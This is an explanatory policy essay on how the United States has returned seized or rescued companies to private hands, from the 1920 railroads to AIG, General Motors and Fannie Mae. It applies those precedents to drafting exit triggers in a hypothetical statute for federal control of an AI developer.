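# Ending federal control of a seized company and returning it to private hands

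## What has to be undone when federal control ends

The United States government has several times taken charge of private companies, mostly in wars and financial crises, and then had to return them to private hands. It ran most of the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until March 1920. It took over coal mines during the Second World War when strikes threatened production. In 2008 and 2009 it acquired most of the shares of the insurer American International Group (AIG) and of General Motors. Federal control means government power to run a company or use its property, whether or not the government owns it. Return is the legal act that passes that control, or ownership, back to private hands.

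The government can usually take control of a company faster than it can give it back. The Treasury gave up its last claim on AIG four and a half years after the Federal Reserve (2008) announced its rescue loan to the company. Federal control can involve daily command, title to shares or property, debts between the company and the government, lawsuits, and special powers over the business. One order can cover most of these when control begins, but each has to be undone separately, often under different laws and with different parties.

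A statute that let the government take over an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, would raise the same difficulty. Earlier exits from federal control are the nearest thing to evidence about how to write the statute's provisions for returning the company to private hands.

### Four forms of control

The lightest form is seizure of use, in which the government operates the property for a time while the owners keep title. President Woodrow Wilson put the railroads under federal control this way by a proclamation of December 26, 1917 (Director General of Railroads, 1918). The railroad companies kept their shareholders and boards, and the Federal Control Act, passed three months later, allowed them to continue paying regular dividends (U.S. Congress, 1918). Since the government never owned the lines, it could end control by handing them back, without a sale.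 The hard questions were about the property's condition. Congress wanted each railroad returned in about the same repair as at the start, and it wanted the government repaid for betterments, the lasting improvements made during federal control, where their cost was not fairly the government's own.

Ownership is the most extensive form of federal control. Conrail, a freight railroad that Congress put together in the 1970s from bankrupt lines in the Northeast, was government-owned by the time of its sale. So was USEC, the uranium enrichment company. The government had built the enrichment business itself rather than seizing it, but the case is relevant here because the company handled uranium. When the government owns a company, there is no earlier owner to take it back, so the government has to find buyers and settle on a price. It sold both companies through public offerings, in which investment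 banks sell shares to the public.

A large shareholding falls between the two. The government holds enough stock to choose the board, but private shareholders remain and the company keeps its own management. The government received a 79.9% interest in AIG and a veto over dividends under the terms of a Federal Reserve loan of up to $85 billion. It owned 60.8% of the new General Motors after the 2009 bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (TARP is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bailout fund). The government exits by selling its shares in batches, because few buyers could take the whole block. At General Motors, the Treasury could not sell gradually on the market because the new company's shares did not yet trade, and a private sale would have raised doubts about whether the public got a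 fair price.

Selling a stake in stages also makes it unclear when federal control ends. The government lost its majority at General Motors in November 2010, when the public offering cut its stake to 32%, but limits on executive pay and a ban on owning corporate jets stayed in force until it sold its last share in December 2013. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 but still held warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. If a drafter writes "control ends when the government has sold its stake," that could therefore refer to any of several dates.

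The remaining form is conservatorship, in which a public official runs a company while its shares remain in existence. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has been conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, since September 2008, when their boards consented. FHFA's *Conservatorship* describes the agency as holding the powers of management, boards and shareholders while the two firms continue as business corporations. According to FHFA's answers to common questions, the conservator takes over the rights of every stockholder, officer and director in the company as soon as FHFA's director signs the order.

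The matching exit is release, in which the official gives those powers back. Release is simpler than a sale in principle, but the Treasury has put money into both firms and holds preferred stock and warrants in return, so release alone would leave the government with a very large claim on each. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to take up the ownership structure in "the next year, the year after." By November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) described the privatization effort as having collapsed.

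The forms can overlap, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show, and an exit then has to undo each layer.

### Five matters to settle

When federal control ends, whatever form it took, someone has to decide who will run the company, who will own it, what money is owed, who is responsible for lawsuits, and which government powers end.

Deciding who will run the company is easy if the old management never left, as with the railroads, but harder if the government chose the company's leaders. The Treasury chose the first board of the new General Motors, and directors do not lose their seats just because the shareholder who chose them sells its shares. An exit plan needs a date for new board elections, or at least a rule on whether the government's directors may stay.

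Control of a company can be separate from ownership, and in AI companies the separation is unusually wide. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes the share structure that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing. One special share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and another gives a company held by the founders 50.1% of the votes. Neither has any claim on the firm's economic value. A government that took those two shares would run Anthropic while nearly all of its value stayed with other investors. The government could not sensibly return control to private hands by selling the shares in a public offering, since the buyer would get control of the company but no profits. The statute would have to name who should hold the two shares next.

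When federal control ends, the government may owe the owners for the use of their property, and the company may owe the government for loans or improvements. When Congress ended federal control of the railroads in the *Transportation Act of 1920*, it told the President to settle all such accounts "as soon as practicable" and set aside another $200 million for the purpose. Control ended on a fixed day, but settling the accounts took longer. In the 2008 rescues, the question was mostly whether taxpayers would get their money back. They did on AIG, where the U.S. Treasury put the combined gain for itself and the Federal Reserve at $22.7 billion. On General Motors, the Congressional Research Service found a shortfall of about $10.5 billion.

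Drafters are most likely to forget about lawsuits. If a train injured a passenger in 1919, the government was operating the line, not the railroad company. By the time the case came to court, the government no longer ran it either. Congress therefore had the President name an agent whom people could sue in the railroad's place, in the same courts as before, within the ordinary time limits and at most two years from the act's passage. General Motors dealt with claims through bankruptcy instead. The old corporation kept the polluted sites, the asbestos claims and some claims over defective products, so the new one started without them. This helped the new company's share price but was presumably worse for the people with claims.

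Ending federal control also means ending government powers over the company. The 1920 act listed seven groups of presidential powers that were to end, among them the power to operate the railroads, supervise the companies and set rates. But the President could still inspect the railroads' property and records until all the business of federal control was finished, and a company that obstructed an inspection faced a penalty of $500 a day. The act also left in place the power to take over transport systems again in wartime. Any power or claim that the government keeps after return is a residual right. A related device is the covenant, a binding promise about the company's conduct that still applies after return, for example to keep a plant open or to refuse certain foreign buyers. By contrast, the Treasury had no residual interest in AIG once the company had bought back the warrants, for about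 $25 million.

### The main cases

The table gives the earliest wartime seizure of the coal mines. The government took mines again later in 1943 and once more in 1946.

| Case | Form of control | Start | End | Length | Method of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Seizure of use | December 1917 | March 1, 1920 | 26 months | Handed back on a date fixed by Congress |
| Coal mines | Seizure of use | May 1943 | October 1943 | 5 months | Handed back |
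| Conrail | Ownership | April 1976 | March 1987 | 11 years | Public offering |
| USEC | Ownership | July 1993 | July 1998 | 5 years | Public offering |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Conservatorship | September 2008 | Not ended by December 2026 | More than 18 years | None so far |
| AIG | Large shareholding | September 2008 | December 2012 (last shares) | 4 years 3 months | Six public offerings |
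| General Motors | Large shareholding | July 2009 | December 2013 | 4 years 5 months | Public offering, sale to the company, gradual market sales |

The two cases in which the government seized the use of a company without taking ownership were the shortest, which fits the idea that handing a company back is simpler than selling one. Seven cases are too few to show much more than that. The reasons for taking control varied as much as the forms of control, and they could also affect how long it lasted, since a strike ends sooner than a housing market collapse.

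### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The rule covers company shares, patents and copyrights as well as land, and Porcaro notes that the clause otherwise does little to limit what the government may take. Courts usually start from market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Where the government takes only the use of property, the payment works more like rent. For the railroads, the 1918 act let the President guarantee each company a yearly sum of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could be guaranteed up to $10 million a year. The government kept anything the line earned above the guarantee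 and covered any shortfall. A company that thought the offer too low could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government.

What the government pays for at the start largely determines what it must give back at the end. Owners who received rent expect their property back, while those who received the full price have sold it and have no obvious right to buy the company back when the emergency ends, unless Congress gives them one. Cases between these two are harder. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its planned public offering, and Porcaro argues that the government might seize its two controlling shares for far less than that, though he calls the approach novel and thinks a court might be skeptical. If it worked, the other investors would have received little or nothing and would still hold their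 shares, so they would have a strong interest in the terms of return but possibly no say in them.

Legal authority for a seizure is a separate problem from price. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, and shareholders of an AI company would surely raise the same objection to a seizure by executive order alone. This is one reason to expect a statute, which would give Congress a chance to set the terms for returning the company to private hands in advance.

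### What an AI developer consists of

An AI developer has far less physical property to seize than a railroad, which is mostly track, land and rolling stock. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. These are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The developer also needs very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers, and it may rent much of this computing capacity from other companies. It has staff, a few of whom know how to train the next model. It holds training data, records of experiments, and whatever its customers have typed or uploaded. It also depends on contracts with cloud providers, customers, investors and owners of licensed material.

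These parts cannot all be returned in the same way. The government can keep a copy of the weights it returns, which it could not do with a locomotive. Rented chips belong to an owner that was never under federal control and may have leased them to someone else. Employees can resign on the day of the seizure, and no statute can order them back when federal control ends. Customers can leave too. The 1918 standard of returning property in about the same repair is also hard to apply to a developer, because its main product can fall behind its rivals' within months and technology returned unchanged after 26 months would be worth little.

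The federal government had not seized any AI developer by early December 2026, and Porcaro, writing in November, treats the possibility as hypothetical. Officials already have a good deal of influence, though. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, run under a framework that the administration had not published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also reportedly floated a 5% public stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Neither the licensing arrangement nor a stake that small amounts to federal control in the sense used for the railroads or AIG, because the companies'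 own boards still run them.

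## Deciding whether and when control ends

An exit trigger is the date, event or finding that ends federal control under a statute. Before choosing one, Congress has to decide whether it wants control to end at all. Two prominent 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI developers include no exit.

### Whether control should end

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would make the public half-owner of every large AI company. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would owe a one-time tax, paid in enough newly issued shares to give the Treasury 50% of each class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but those shares would amount to half the company. If the company issued more stock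 later, it would owe the government an equal number of shares, so the public's stake could not fall below half.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Half the votes can block a decision that needs a majority but cannot pass one. Sanders seems to have wanted mainly the veto, since he spoke of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But when the other shares are spread among many investors, a single holder of half the votes would usually win, so the bill comes close to federal control.

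It is less clear whether the fund could ever sell its shares. Roll Call reported that it would not be allowed to, but the bill provides only that no payout from the fund may require a sale. It does not ban sales for other reasons, and it directs any "income or gain" from the shares into the fund, where a gain would normally come from selling. However, it does not expressly authorize sales or set a date or condition for them. A future commission could probably choose to sell, but no one could require it to.

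The best argument for the bill is that developers trained their models on the writing, art and code of many millions of people, mostly without paying them. Sanders concludes that the public should own part of the result. Unlike an emergency, the public's contribution to the training data does not diminish over time, so if he is right, there is no obvious reason for public ownership to end.

The promised payments are a weaker point. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The payout would total about $350 billion a year. Sanders expects dividends to fund the payments but grants that many AI firms make no profit. Private investors would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out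 around $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion.

The bill also ties votes to dividends, but the two could end at different times, since shares without votes would pay the same dividends. A Congress that accepted the argument about training data but was wary of permanent control could let the commission's votes lapse after some years and keep the public's share of the profits. This would also partly meet an objection from the American Action Forum. Its paper *An End to AI Competition* warns that putting federal representatives with a common agenda on the boards of competing companies could lead to widespread coordination. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts this could be enforced when all the representatives have the same goals.

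In a second proposal, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) start from the opposite expectation, that AI developers may turn out to be worth very little to investors. They point out that a leading model costs a great deal to train and goes out of date within months. The best models are much alike, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source rivals a few months behind give theirs away. Investors may therefore give up on the companies even though many people find the products useful. In that case, Schneier and Sanders argue, the government should take the companies over and run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a public utility. They propose no end to government control, presumably because they doubt that a private owner could ever make the business profitable.

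A service can be worth a lot to its users and nothing to its shareholders. But if free models are only a few months behind, a failed developer's users could switch to those and might not lose much. And investors had not rejected the companies by late 2026, when Anthropic was still planning its public offering. Schneier and Sanders would also move staff to civil service pay and let anyone who disliked it leave. The government could then be left with an organization that can no longer train a leading model, and a later Congress that wanted to return the company to private hands would have little to return.

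In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against any government ownership. He objects to partial stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright takeovers. His best argument is that no one can tell in advance which technical approaches and uses of AI will work, and people find out through competition, as many firms try and many of them fail. If the government owns part of the industry, officials have to choose which firms to support without that information. Thierer thinks broad taxes or general regulations could address worries about AI with fewer drawbacks.

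If Thierer is right, every month of federal control prevents experiments that would otherwise have happened, and no one can see what was lost. That is a reason to keep periods of control short and to make the government justify each extension. The argument is weaker where the fear is of a single catastrophic failure, because people can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it.

President Trump has taken a position somewhere between these. In June 2026 he talked of making the public partners in AI companies through government stakes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In an interview published in October he ruled out nationalizing the leading labs, but when asked about taking shares in them he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

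A drafter does not have to settle this dispute. If Congress accepts Senator Sanders's argument, it should pass an ownership law and defend it as one. An emergency statute needs a way to end federal control in either case, because its reason for taking control is temporary. It should not let the government take a company because of a threat and then keep it for the dividends without ever having to win the argument for public ownership.

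### Four exit triggers

Most exit rules use one of four triggers, or some combination of them.

| Exit trigger | Example | Who must act for control to end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Railroads, March 1, 1920 | No one, once Congress has set the date |
| Set time after an emergency | Plants seized in the Second World War | The President, by proclaiming the emergency over |
| Measured condition | The same plants, once production recovered | Whoever certifies that the condition is met |
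| Official's discretion | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The official |

A fixed date is the simplest way to end control. No one has to certify anything, and owners, lenders and employees can plan around it. But Congress has to choose the date before it knows how long the problem will last, so control could end while the danger continues or last long after it has passed. A company that disliked the government's changes could also stall until the date arrived, and officials could spend the last few weeks taking whatever they wanted to keep. Congress can move the date, but only by passing a new law, which members have to vote on in public.

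Congress can have control end a set time after the emergency does, so that it does not have to guess how long the emergency will last. The 1918 railroad act did this, limiting control to 21 months after the peace. But someone still has to declare the emergency over, and that is usually the President, who also controls the company. Making the emergency expire regularly may not help if the President alone can renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and successive presidents kept renewing the one over Iran that began in 1979.

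With a measured condition, control ends when some quantity or finding reaches a level Congress set in advance. This ties the exit to the reason for the seizure, which neither kind of time limit does very well, but it requires something measurable and someone to measure it. Discretion requires neither, so it is the easiest trigger to write and to leave unused.

### Seized plants and the coal mines

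In June 1943, the U.S. Congress set a measurable condition for ending federal control when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act over President Franklin Roosevelt's veto. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* discusses the act, also named for its sponsors Howard Smith and Tom Connally, in the context of that year's coal strike. The act let the President seize mines and factories when strikes held up the war effort. Section 3 required the government to return a seized plant "as soon as practicable," and no later than 60 days after the plant regained its pre-seizure productive efficiency. Even if a plant had not recovered, the government's authority to operate it ended six months after the President proclaimed the end of hostilities.

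The 60-day rule had several strengths. A mine's output before a strike was on record, which provided a baseline. The rule also matched the purpose of the seizure, which was to restore production, so the government could not keep a factory merely because it thought the owner was a bad employer.

But Congress did not name anyone to decide when productive efficiency had recovered, and it set no penalty for holding a plant longer than the rule allowed. The rule also depended on output, not on whether the labor dispute that had interrupted it was settled. While the government held a plant, the old wages and conditions stayed in force unless the National War Labor Board changed them, so production could recover fully while the dispute remained.

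This is roughly what happened with coal in 1943. The government seized the mines in May, before the act passed, but section 3 also covered earlier seizures. The government had given the mines back by mid-October, and the 60-day rule may well have hastened their return. On November 1, with the miners on strike again, it seized the mines a second time.

Miners who preferred the government to their usual employers could also have exploited the rule by keeping output slightly below its old level to delay the return. Congress partly foresaw this and made it a crime, with up to a year in prison, to organize a strike or slowdown at a plant in government hands, but it exempted individuals who simply stopped working. The owners wanted the condition met but could do little to meet it, because the government was now in charge of production.

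The coal seizure of 1946 was a harder test. President Harry Truman took the soft-coal mines that May, during a national strike. About a week later his interior secretary signed a contract with the miners' union, and the miners went back to work. Under the 60-day rule the owners might have hoped to have their mines back by the fall, but they waited until the end of June 1947, some 13 months after the seizure. The return was delayed because the owners had not agreed to the contract and the miners struck again in November. It finally came about through the backstop rather than the measured condition. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the act ended six months later, as a note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) records.

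Even the backstop depended on the President, who decided when to proclaim hostilities over. Truman did so almost 16 months after Japan surrendered in September 1945. The act barred new seizures after the proclamation, so if he had issued it when the fighting stopped, he could not have used the act to seize the mines in 1946. But Congress could end the act without him, because section 10 let the two houses do so by concurrent resolution, which needs no signature. A modern statute could not rely on that, since Congress can now end control only by a law presented to the President.

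### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the main example of control that ends only when officials decide to end it. The 2008 law that allowed their conservatorship sets no end date. Georgetown University's Steers Center says the conservatorship was presented as a temporary "time-out" but became a "durable and politically convenient operating model."

Part of the explanation is the Treasury's financial claim on the firms. Its preferred stock ranks ahead of all their other shares, and the amount it must receive before other shareholders get anything is called the liquidation preference. Its warrants would let it buy 79.9% of each firm's common stock for almost nothing. For several years the firms handed over nearly all their profits. Since 2019 they have been able to keep profits and build up capital, as the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie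 Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* explains, but this has not brought private shareholders any closer to being paid. An analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations* noted that all of Fannie Mae's net income goes to increase the Treasury's liquidation preference.

Fannie Mae (2026) reported net income of $4.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026. According to the analyst, a profit of that size raises the firm's net worth by about $4.2 billion but also adds $4.2 billion to the claim that ranks ahead of the private shareholders. The shareholders are therefore no better off, and continued profits cannot free the firm from the claim.

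Anyone who bought new shares would also rank behind the Treasury's liquidation preference, so the Treasury would have to deal with it before any full sale. It could cancel the preference, but that would be a very large gift to the existing shareholders, some of whom bought their shares cheaply in the hope that this would happen. Critics warned that privatization could bring billions of dollars to important Trump supporters (GBH, *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky*, 2026). The Treasury could instead convert its preferred stock into common stock, which would leave the existing shareholders with very little. It could also do nothing, which would keep new investors away. In July the investor Michael Burry was watching the liquidation preference and a 2028 deadline (Sinnock, *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook*, 2026). The Treasury's warrants expire in September 2028.

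The firms are also short of capital. According to the Real Estate Roundtable, they had a combined net worth of $179 billion in early 2026, against a regulatory requirement of $328 billion. Fannie Mae's part of the requirement was $187 billion. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) put its net worth at $116.5 billion at the end of June, up $7.5 billion in six months. At that rate it would need almost five more years to reach the requirement. Reaching it would not trigger release, which would still need a decision by FHFA and the consent of the Treasury.

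Hardly anyone inside the firms can press for that decision. Fannie Mae's directors owe their duties only to FHFA, not to the company or its shareholders. Bill Pulte, who as FHFA's director runs the conservatorship and has the main say over the company's release, has also chaired its board since March 2025. In June 2026 he took on another job as the government's intelligence chief, and analysts expected this to delay privatization further (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*).

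Dates that officials only announce have not been very useful. The Structured Finance Association's *Bessent Says Decisions on GSEs to Come out in September or October* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected decisions that September or October and thought selling a 3% to 6% stake could raise $30 billion or more. In National Mortgage News' *GSE 'IPO' ready for 2.5-5% initial sale if Trump OKs*, Pulte later called the firms "definitely ready" for a sale of 2.5% to 5%. Pascus reported that the effort had collapsed by November 2026. A small sale would not have ended federal control anyway, because FHFA would also have exercised the new shareholders' rights.

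Keeping the firms may be the right choice. They support roughly 70% of American home loans, according to GBH, and critics fear that release would raise mortgage rates. Bessent has said that any plan must take this into account. Meanwhile, the firms make money and people get their mortgages. An official who released them would take the blame if rates jumped, and waiting carries no comparable risk. No law requires anyone to weigh these considerations by a set date and defend the decision, so the conservatorship continues by default.

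### Exit triggers for an AI developer

Discretion would probably work even worse for an AI developer. If an official released the company and one of its models later caused a disaster, the official would be blamed. The harm from keeping control too long would be much harder to see. Meanwhile, the government would have the use of the models and perhaps the profits. Trump has already spoken warmly of the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made the government about $60 billion, as Stan reported. Officials could well come to like owning a leading AI company.

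A fixed end date would have to be soon, because a developer's models go out of date quickly. A set time after an emergency is less promising, because dangers from AI seldom end with anything as definite as a surrender. The remaining option is to end control when a measured condition is met. In 1943 Congress could make that condition a return to the situation before the seizure. With an AI developer, that situation would often be the problem, so Congress would need a new standard. Three candidates seem worth considering.

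**An independent safety finding.** Federal control could end once outside experts find that the company can run itself safely. A panel separate from the agency operating the company should make this finding, since the agency would be judging its own work and deciding its own future. The commission in Senator Sanders's bill is a possible model. Its seven members serve five-year terms, the President can remove them only for cause, and no more than four may come from one party. They may not hold any financial interest in a large AI company, or work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

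A panel based on the same model could fail to act. Under the bill, the President must nominate each commissioner within 30 days of receiving a list of names from congressional leaders, but the leaders have no deadline for sending the lists, so without them there would be no commission. A statute that made return depend on such a panel would need to provide for empty seats, tied votes, and a panel that keeps asking for more evidence. Continuing control by default is cautious in the short run, but it would put the company in Fannie Mae's position. Returning the company by default is less risky than it may sound, because the government could keep some rights over it and ordinary safety law would still apply.

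The wording of the standard matters at least as much. If the panel had to find the company's models "safe," it might never be able to, since no one can prove that about any leading model. It would be fairer to return the company once it was no more dangerous than the developers that the government had left alone. The company could game this standard by training its models to do well on the panel's tests, so the panel should keep some of its tests secret. It should also examine how the company trains and guards its models, because a finding about one model soon goes out of date. The government could game the standard more easily, because it would be running the company and could delay the finding for as long as it liked by doing the safety work slowly. The mine owners of 1943 faced the same problem. The remedy would be to let the old management submit its own safety plan to the panel.

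**Rivals reaching the same capability.** The government might seize a developer because its model can do something dangerous that no other model can, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Once several other companies have models that can do the same, controlling the first company would no longer protect anyone. If rivals are only a few months behind, this condition could be met soon.

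A government testing body could certify that rivals have caught up by giving the seized model and its rivals the same tests. The statute should fix the tests and the required scores at the time of seizure. Otherwise the required scores would rise as the seized company improved its model under federal control, and rivals might never reach them. If the testing body failed to act, the harm would be smaller than with a safety finding, at least where a rival's model is freely available, because the owners could run the tests themselves and take the results to a court, provided that the statute let them and the tests were not secret.

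The government could prevent the condition from being met by holding rivals back. This is plausible because it was already deciding in 2026 which companies could use new models. The owners would gain if rivals caught up, which gives them and their former employees a reason to pass on what they know. A leak of the model weights would meet the condition overnight, but it would be one of the worst ways to meet it. Congress could refuse to count any rival that had benefited from stolen weights, though it might be difficult to prove that a rival had.

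If the rival that caught up were Chinese, many officials would see this as a reason to tighten control rather than end it. The condition makes sense if the purpose of control is to contain a capability, but little sense if it is to stay ahead of another country, so a drafter would have to know which purpose Congress had in mind.

**The end of a named threat.** The government might take over a developer during a war or to stop a particular series of cyberattacks, and control would end when the threat did. The President is the natural person to certify that the threat has ended, because he or she can draw on the intelligence agencies. But Truman was slow to proclaim the end of hostilities, and if a President said nothing, control would continue long after the threat had ended. The President should therefore have to certify at short intervals that the threat continues, and control should end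 if a certificate does not arrive. The Iran emergency suggests that presidents may renew out of habit, so the number of renewals would need a limit.

The easiest way to game this condition is to describe the threat loosely. "Risks from advanced AI" will last as long as advanced AI does, whereas a named group's attacks on the power grid could end. Officials might also substitute a new threat once the first has passed. The statute should treat that as a new seizure, which the government would have to justify from the beginning.

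None of these conditions is reliable enough to be used alone. The 1943 arrangement still looks like the best one available, because meeting a measured condition can end control early and a final date applies if no one acts. An AI statute would have to fix two weaknesses in that arrangement. It would have to name the person who certifies that the condition has been met and give that person a deadline, and it would have to set a final date that does not depend on a presidential proclamation.

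The final date is the part most likely to worry people who take the dangers of AI seriously, because it could arrive when Congress is deadlocked and the company is plainly not ready. But a statute without a final date favors continued control, since returning the company over the President's objection would take two-thirds of both houses. With a final date, extending control takes ordinary majorities and the President's signature, which its supporters ought to be able to get in a real emergency.

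## Handing back property the government only used: the railroads in 1920

During the war, Congress set the terms for returning the railroads. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the owners were to receive yearly payments based on their earlier income, and then get their property back in good repair within 21 months of the peace. The Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921) implies that the payments totaled more than $900 million a year.

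The 21-month limit in section 14 of the act ran only from the date the President proclaimed that the United States had exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so there was no treaty with Germany to proclaim until November 1921. If Congress had done nothing more, the government could have kept the railroads until August 1923, nearly five years after the fighting stopped.

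The President could also end control early by giving up all the railroads together at any time, but from July 1918 he could release a single railroad only if its owners agreed. A railroad's payments stopped on the day of its release, so the U.S. Congress presumably wanted to prevent the government from dropping the weaker companies while keeping the profitable ones.

In section 16, Congress called the act emergency legislation and declared that nothing in it should prejudice future policy on railroad ownership or regulation. This made the act easier to pass in wartime, since members who disagreed about public ownership could all vote for it. But it also meant Congress had promised to return the railroads without deciding what sort of industry they would then be part of.

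### The dispute of 1919

William McAdoo, whom Wilson had appointed director general of the railroads, had made competing companies share terminals, tracks and freight cars. According to Financial History (2024), a shortage of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 had become a mild surplus a year later. McAdoo recommended keeping federal control for another five years so that Congress could work out which changes to make permanent. In January 1919, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts, he argued that 21 months was too short to draw up and carry out a plan for improving the whole system, even if the companies cooperated.

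McAdoo had a point, since it makes little sense to start building a large shared terminal if the railroads using it will be rivals again before it opens. But an official in charge of an industry could say that almost any time limit is too short. The head of a federally controlled AI developer, for example, would probably say that the next model needed a few months more than the statute allowed. McAdoo's case was also weakening as he made it. Shippers and managers had put up with unified operation out of patriotism, and during 1919 the government let shippers choose their own routes again and allowed partly loaded cars to move.

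Many railroad workers wanted federal control to become permanent. Glenn Plumb, a lawyer for the railroad unions, drew up a proposal for public ownership that became known as the Plumb Plan. Representative Thetus Sims of Tennessee introduced it as a bill in August 1919, and *Propose Federal Ownership of Railroads*, a news report from that month, lists the four main railroad unions and the American Federation of Labor among its supporters. The government would buy the railroads at a fair value, which the courts could review. A public corporation would then run them under fifteen directors, five each representing the government, the operating officials and the other employees. Profits would go toward paying off the public bonds, cutting rates and raising wages, according to the encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan*.

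Sims wanted the government to buy at once because he thought it would have to acquire the railroads eventually and the price kept rising. He told a House hearing, in an exchange printed in The Commoner (1919), that the land and lines were growing more valuable through no effort of their owners. The railroads were also adding to their debts without paying any off. He turned out to be wrong about the price. By 1932 the main railroads' operating income had dropped to $326 million, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission (1933), which regulated their rates. That was little more than a third of what the government had guaranteed the owners each year during the war. If the government had bought the railroads in 1919, it would still have been paying interest on the purchase.

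William Jennings Bryan, who had run for president three times, was the witness that day. Bryan (1919), in *The Dual Plan for the Ownership and Operation of Railroads*, wanted to divide public ownership between the federal government and the states. He told Sims that letting states take the parts they were willing to pay for would be a great improvement on purely federal ownership.

The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) opposed the plan, predicting that political parties would fight for control of the railroads and fill them with their supporters, and that employees would vote themselves generous wages at the taxpayers' expense. Ordinary employees would have needed allies to do this, since they had only a third of the board, but the operating officials were also on the payroll and might well have sided with them. The newspaper also asked what Plumb meant by "actual value," since he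 did not accept the companies' own figures for the capital invested in them, and this was a serious gap in a plan to buy an entire industry.

Railroad Workers United, a group that favors public ownership today, reports that 306,720 of the 308,186 railroad employees who voted in a referendum wanted the government to keep control. Most of the railroads' roughly two million employees did not vote, but returning the railroads to private hands still went against the wishes of more than 300,000 workers.

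In December 1919, Wilson announced that he would return the railroads on March 1, 1920. He already had the power to do this, so Congress could no longer delay the return by doing nothing. If it failed to pass a law in time, the companies would get their lines back with no income guarantee and no plan for their debts. Congress finished the Transportation Act on February 28. Wilson's discretion sped up the return of the railroads, unlike Truman's, which later delayed the return of the coal mines. The difference may simply be that Wilson wanted to be rid of the railroads.

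### The end of control and the unfinished business

Section 200, in Title II of the act, ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, and with it the President's main powers over the railroads. Congress made exceptions for business already under way, because otherwise the government would have had to break some of its contracts. The government could still buy locomotives and cars under contracts it had signed before that date, for instance, and could still acquire a railroad's bonds as part of settling accounts with it.

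Some of the property had no earlier owner to return to, such as the boats and barges the government had bought during the war to carry freight on rivers and canals. Section 201 transferred them to the Secretary of War and required him to keep the services running, so the government stayed in shipping after it had left the railroad business. An AI statute would need a similar provision for any chips or data centers the government bought while in control, since the developer would have no obvious right to them.

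Section 202 gave the President a fund for settling the accounts. The fund received new money from the Treasury and whatever the railroads paid back on their debts from the period of federal control. The money did not expire at the end of a year, so the President could keep settling claims without asking Congress for more each time.

Some companies had never agreed with the government on their yearly payment. Under section 203 they could ask for enough to cover their interest, taxes and dividends, and take it without giving up their claim to more. If the Court of Claims later set a lower figure than they had received, they had to repay the difference with 6% interest. A company that needed cash therefore didn't have to accept a poor offer to get it.

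Congress also paid some railroads that the government had not been running. A small line might have lost traffic because federal managers sent trains another way. Section 204 covered such lines if they had competed or connected with a federally controlled railroad and had run at a loss. The Interstate Commerce Commission compared each month's result with the same month before the war, and the Treasury paid the net shortfall. Lines did not have to prove that federal control had caused their losses. This made claims easier to settle, but the Treasury must also have covered some losses caused by ordinary bad management.

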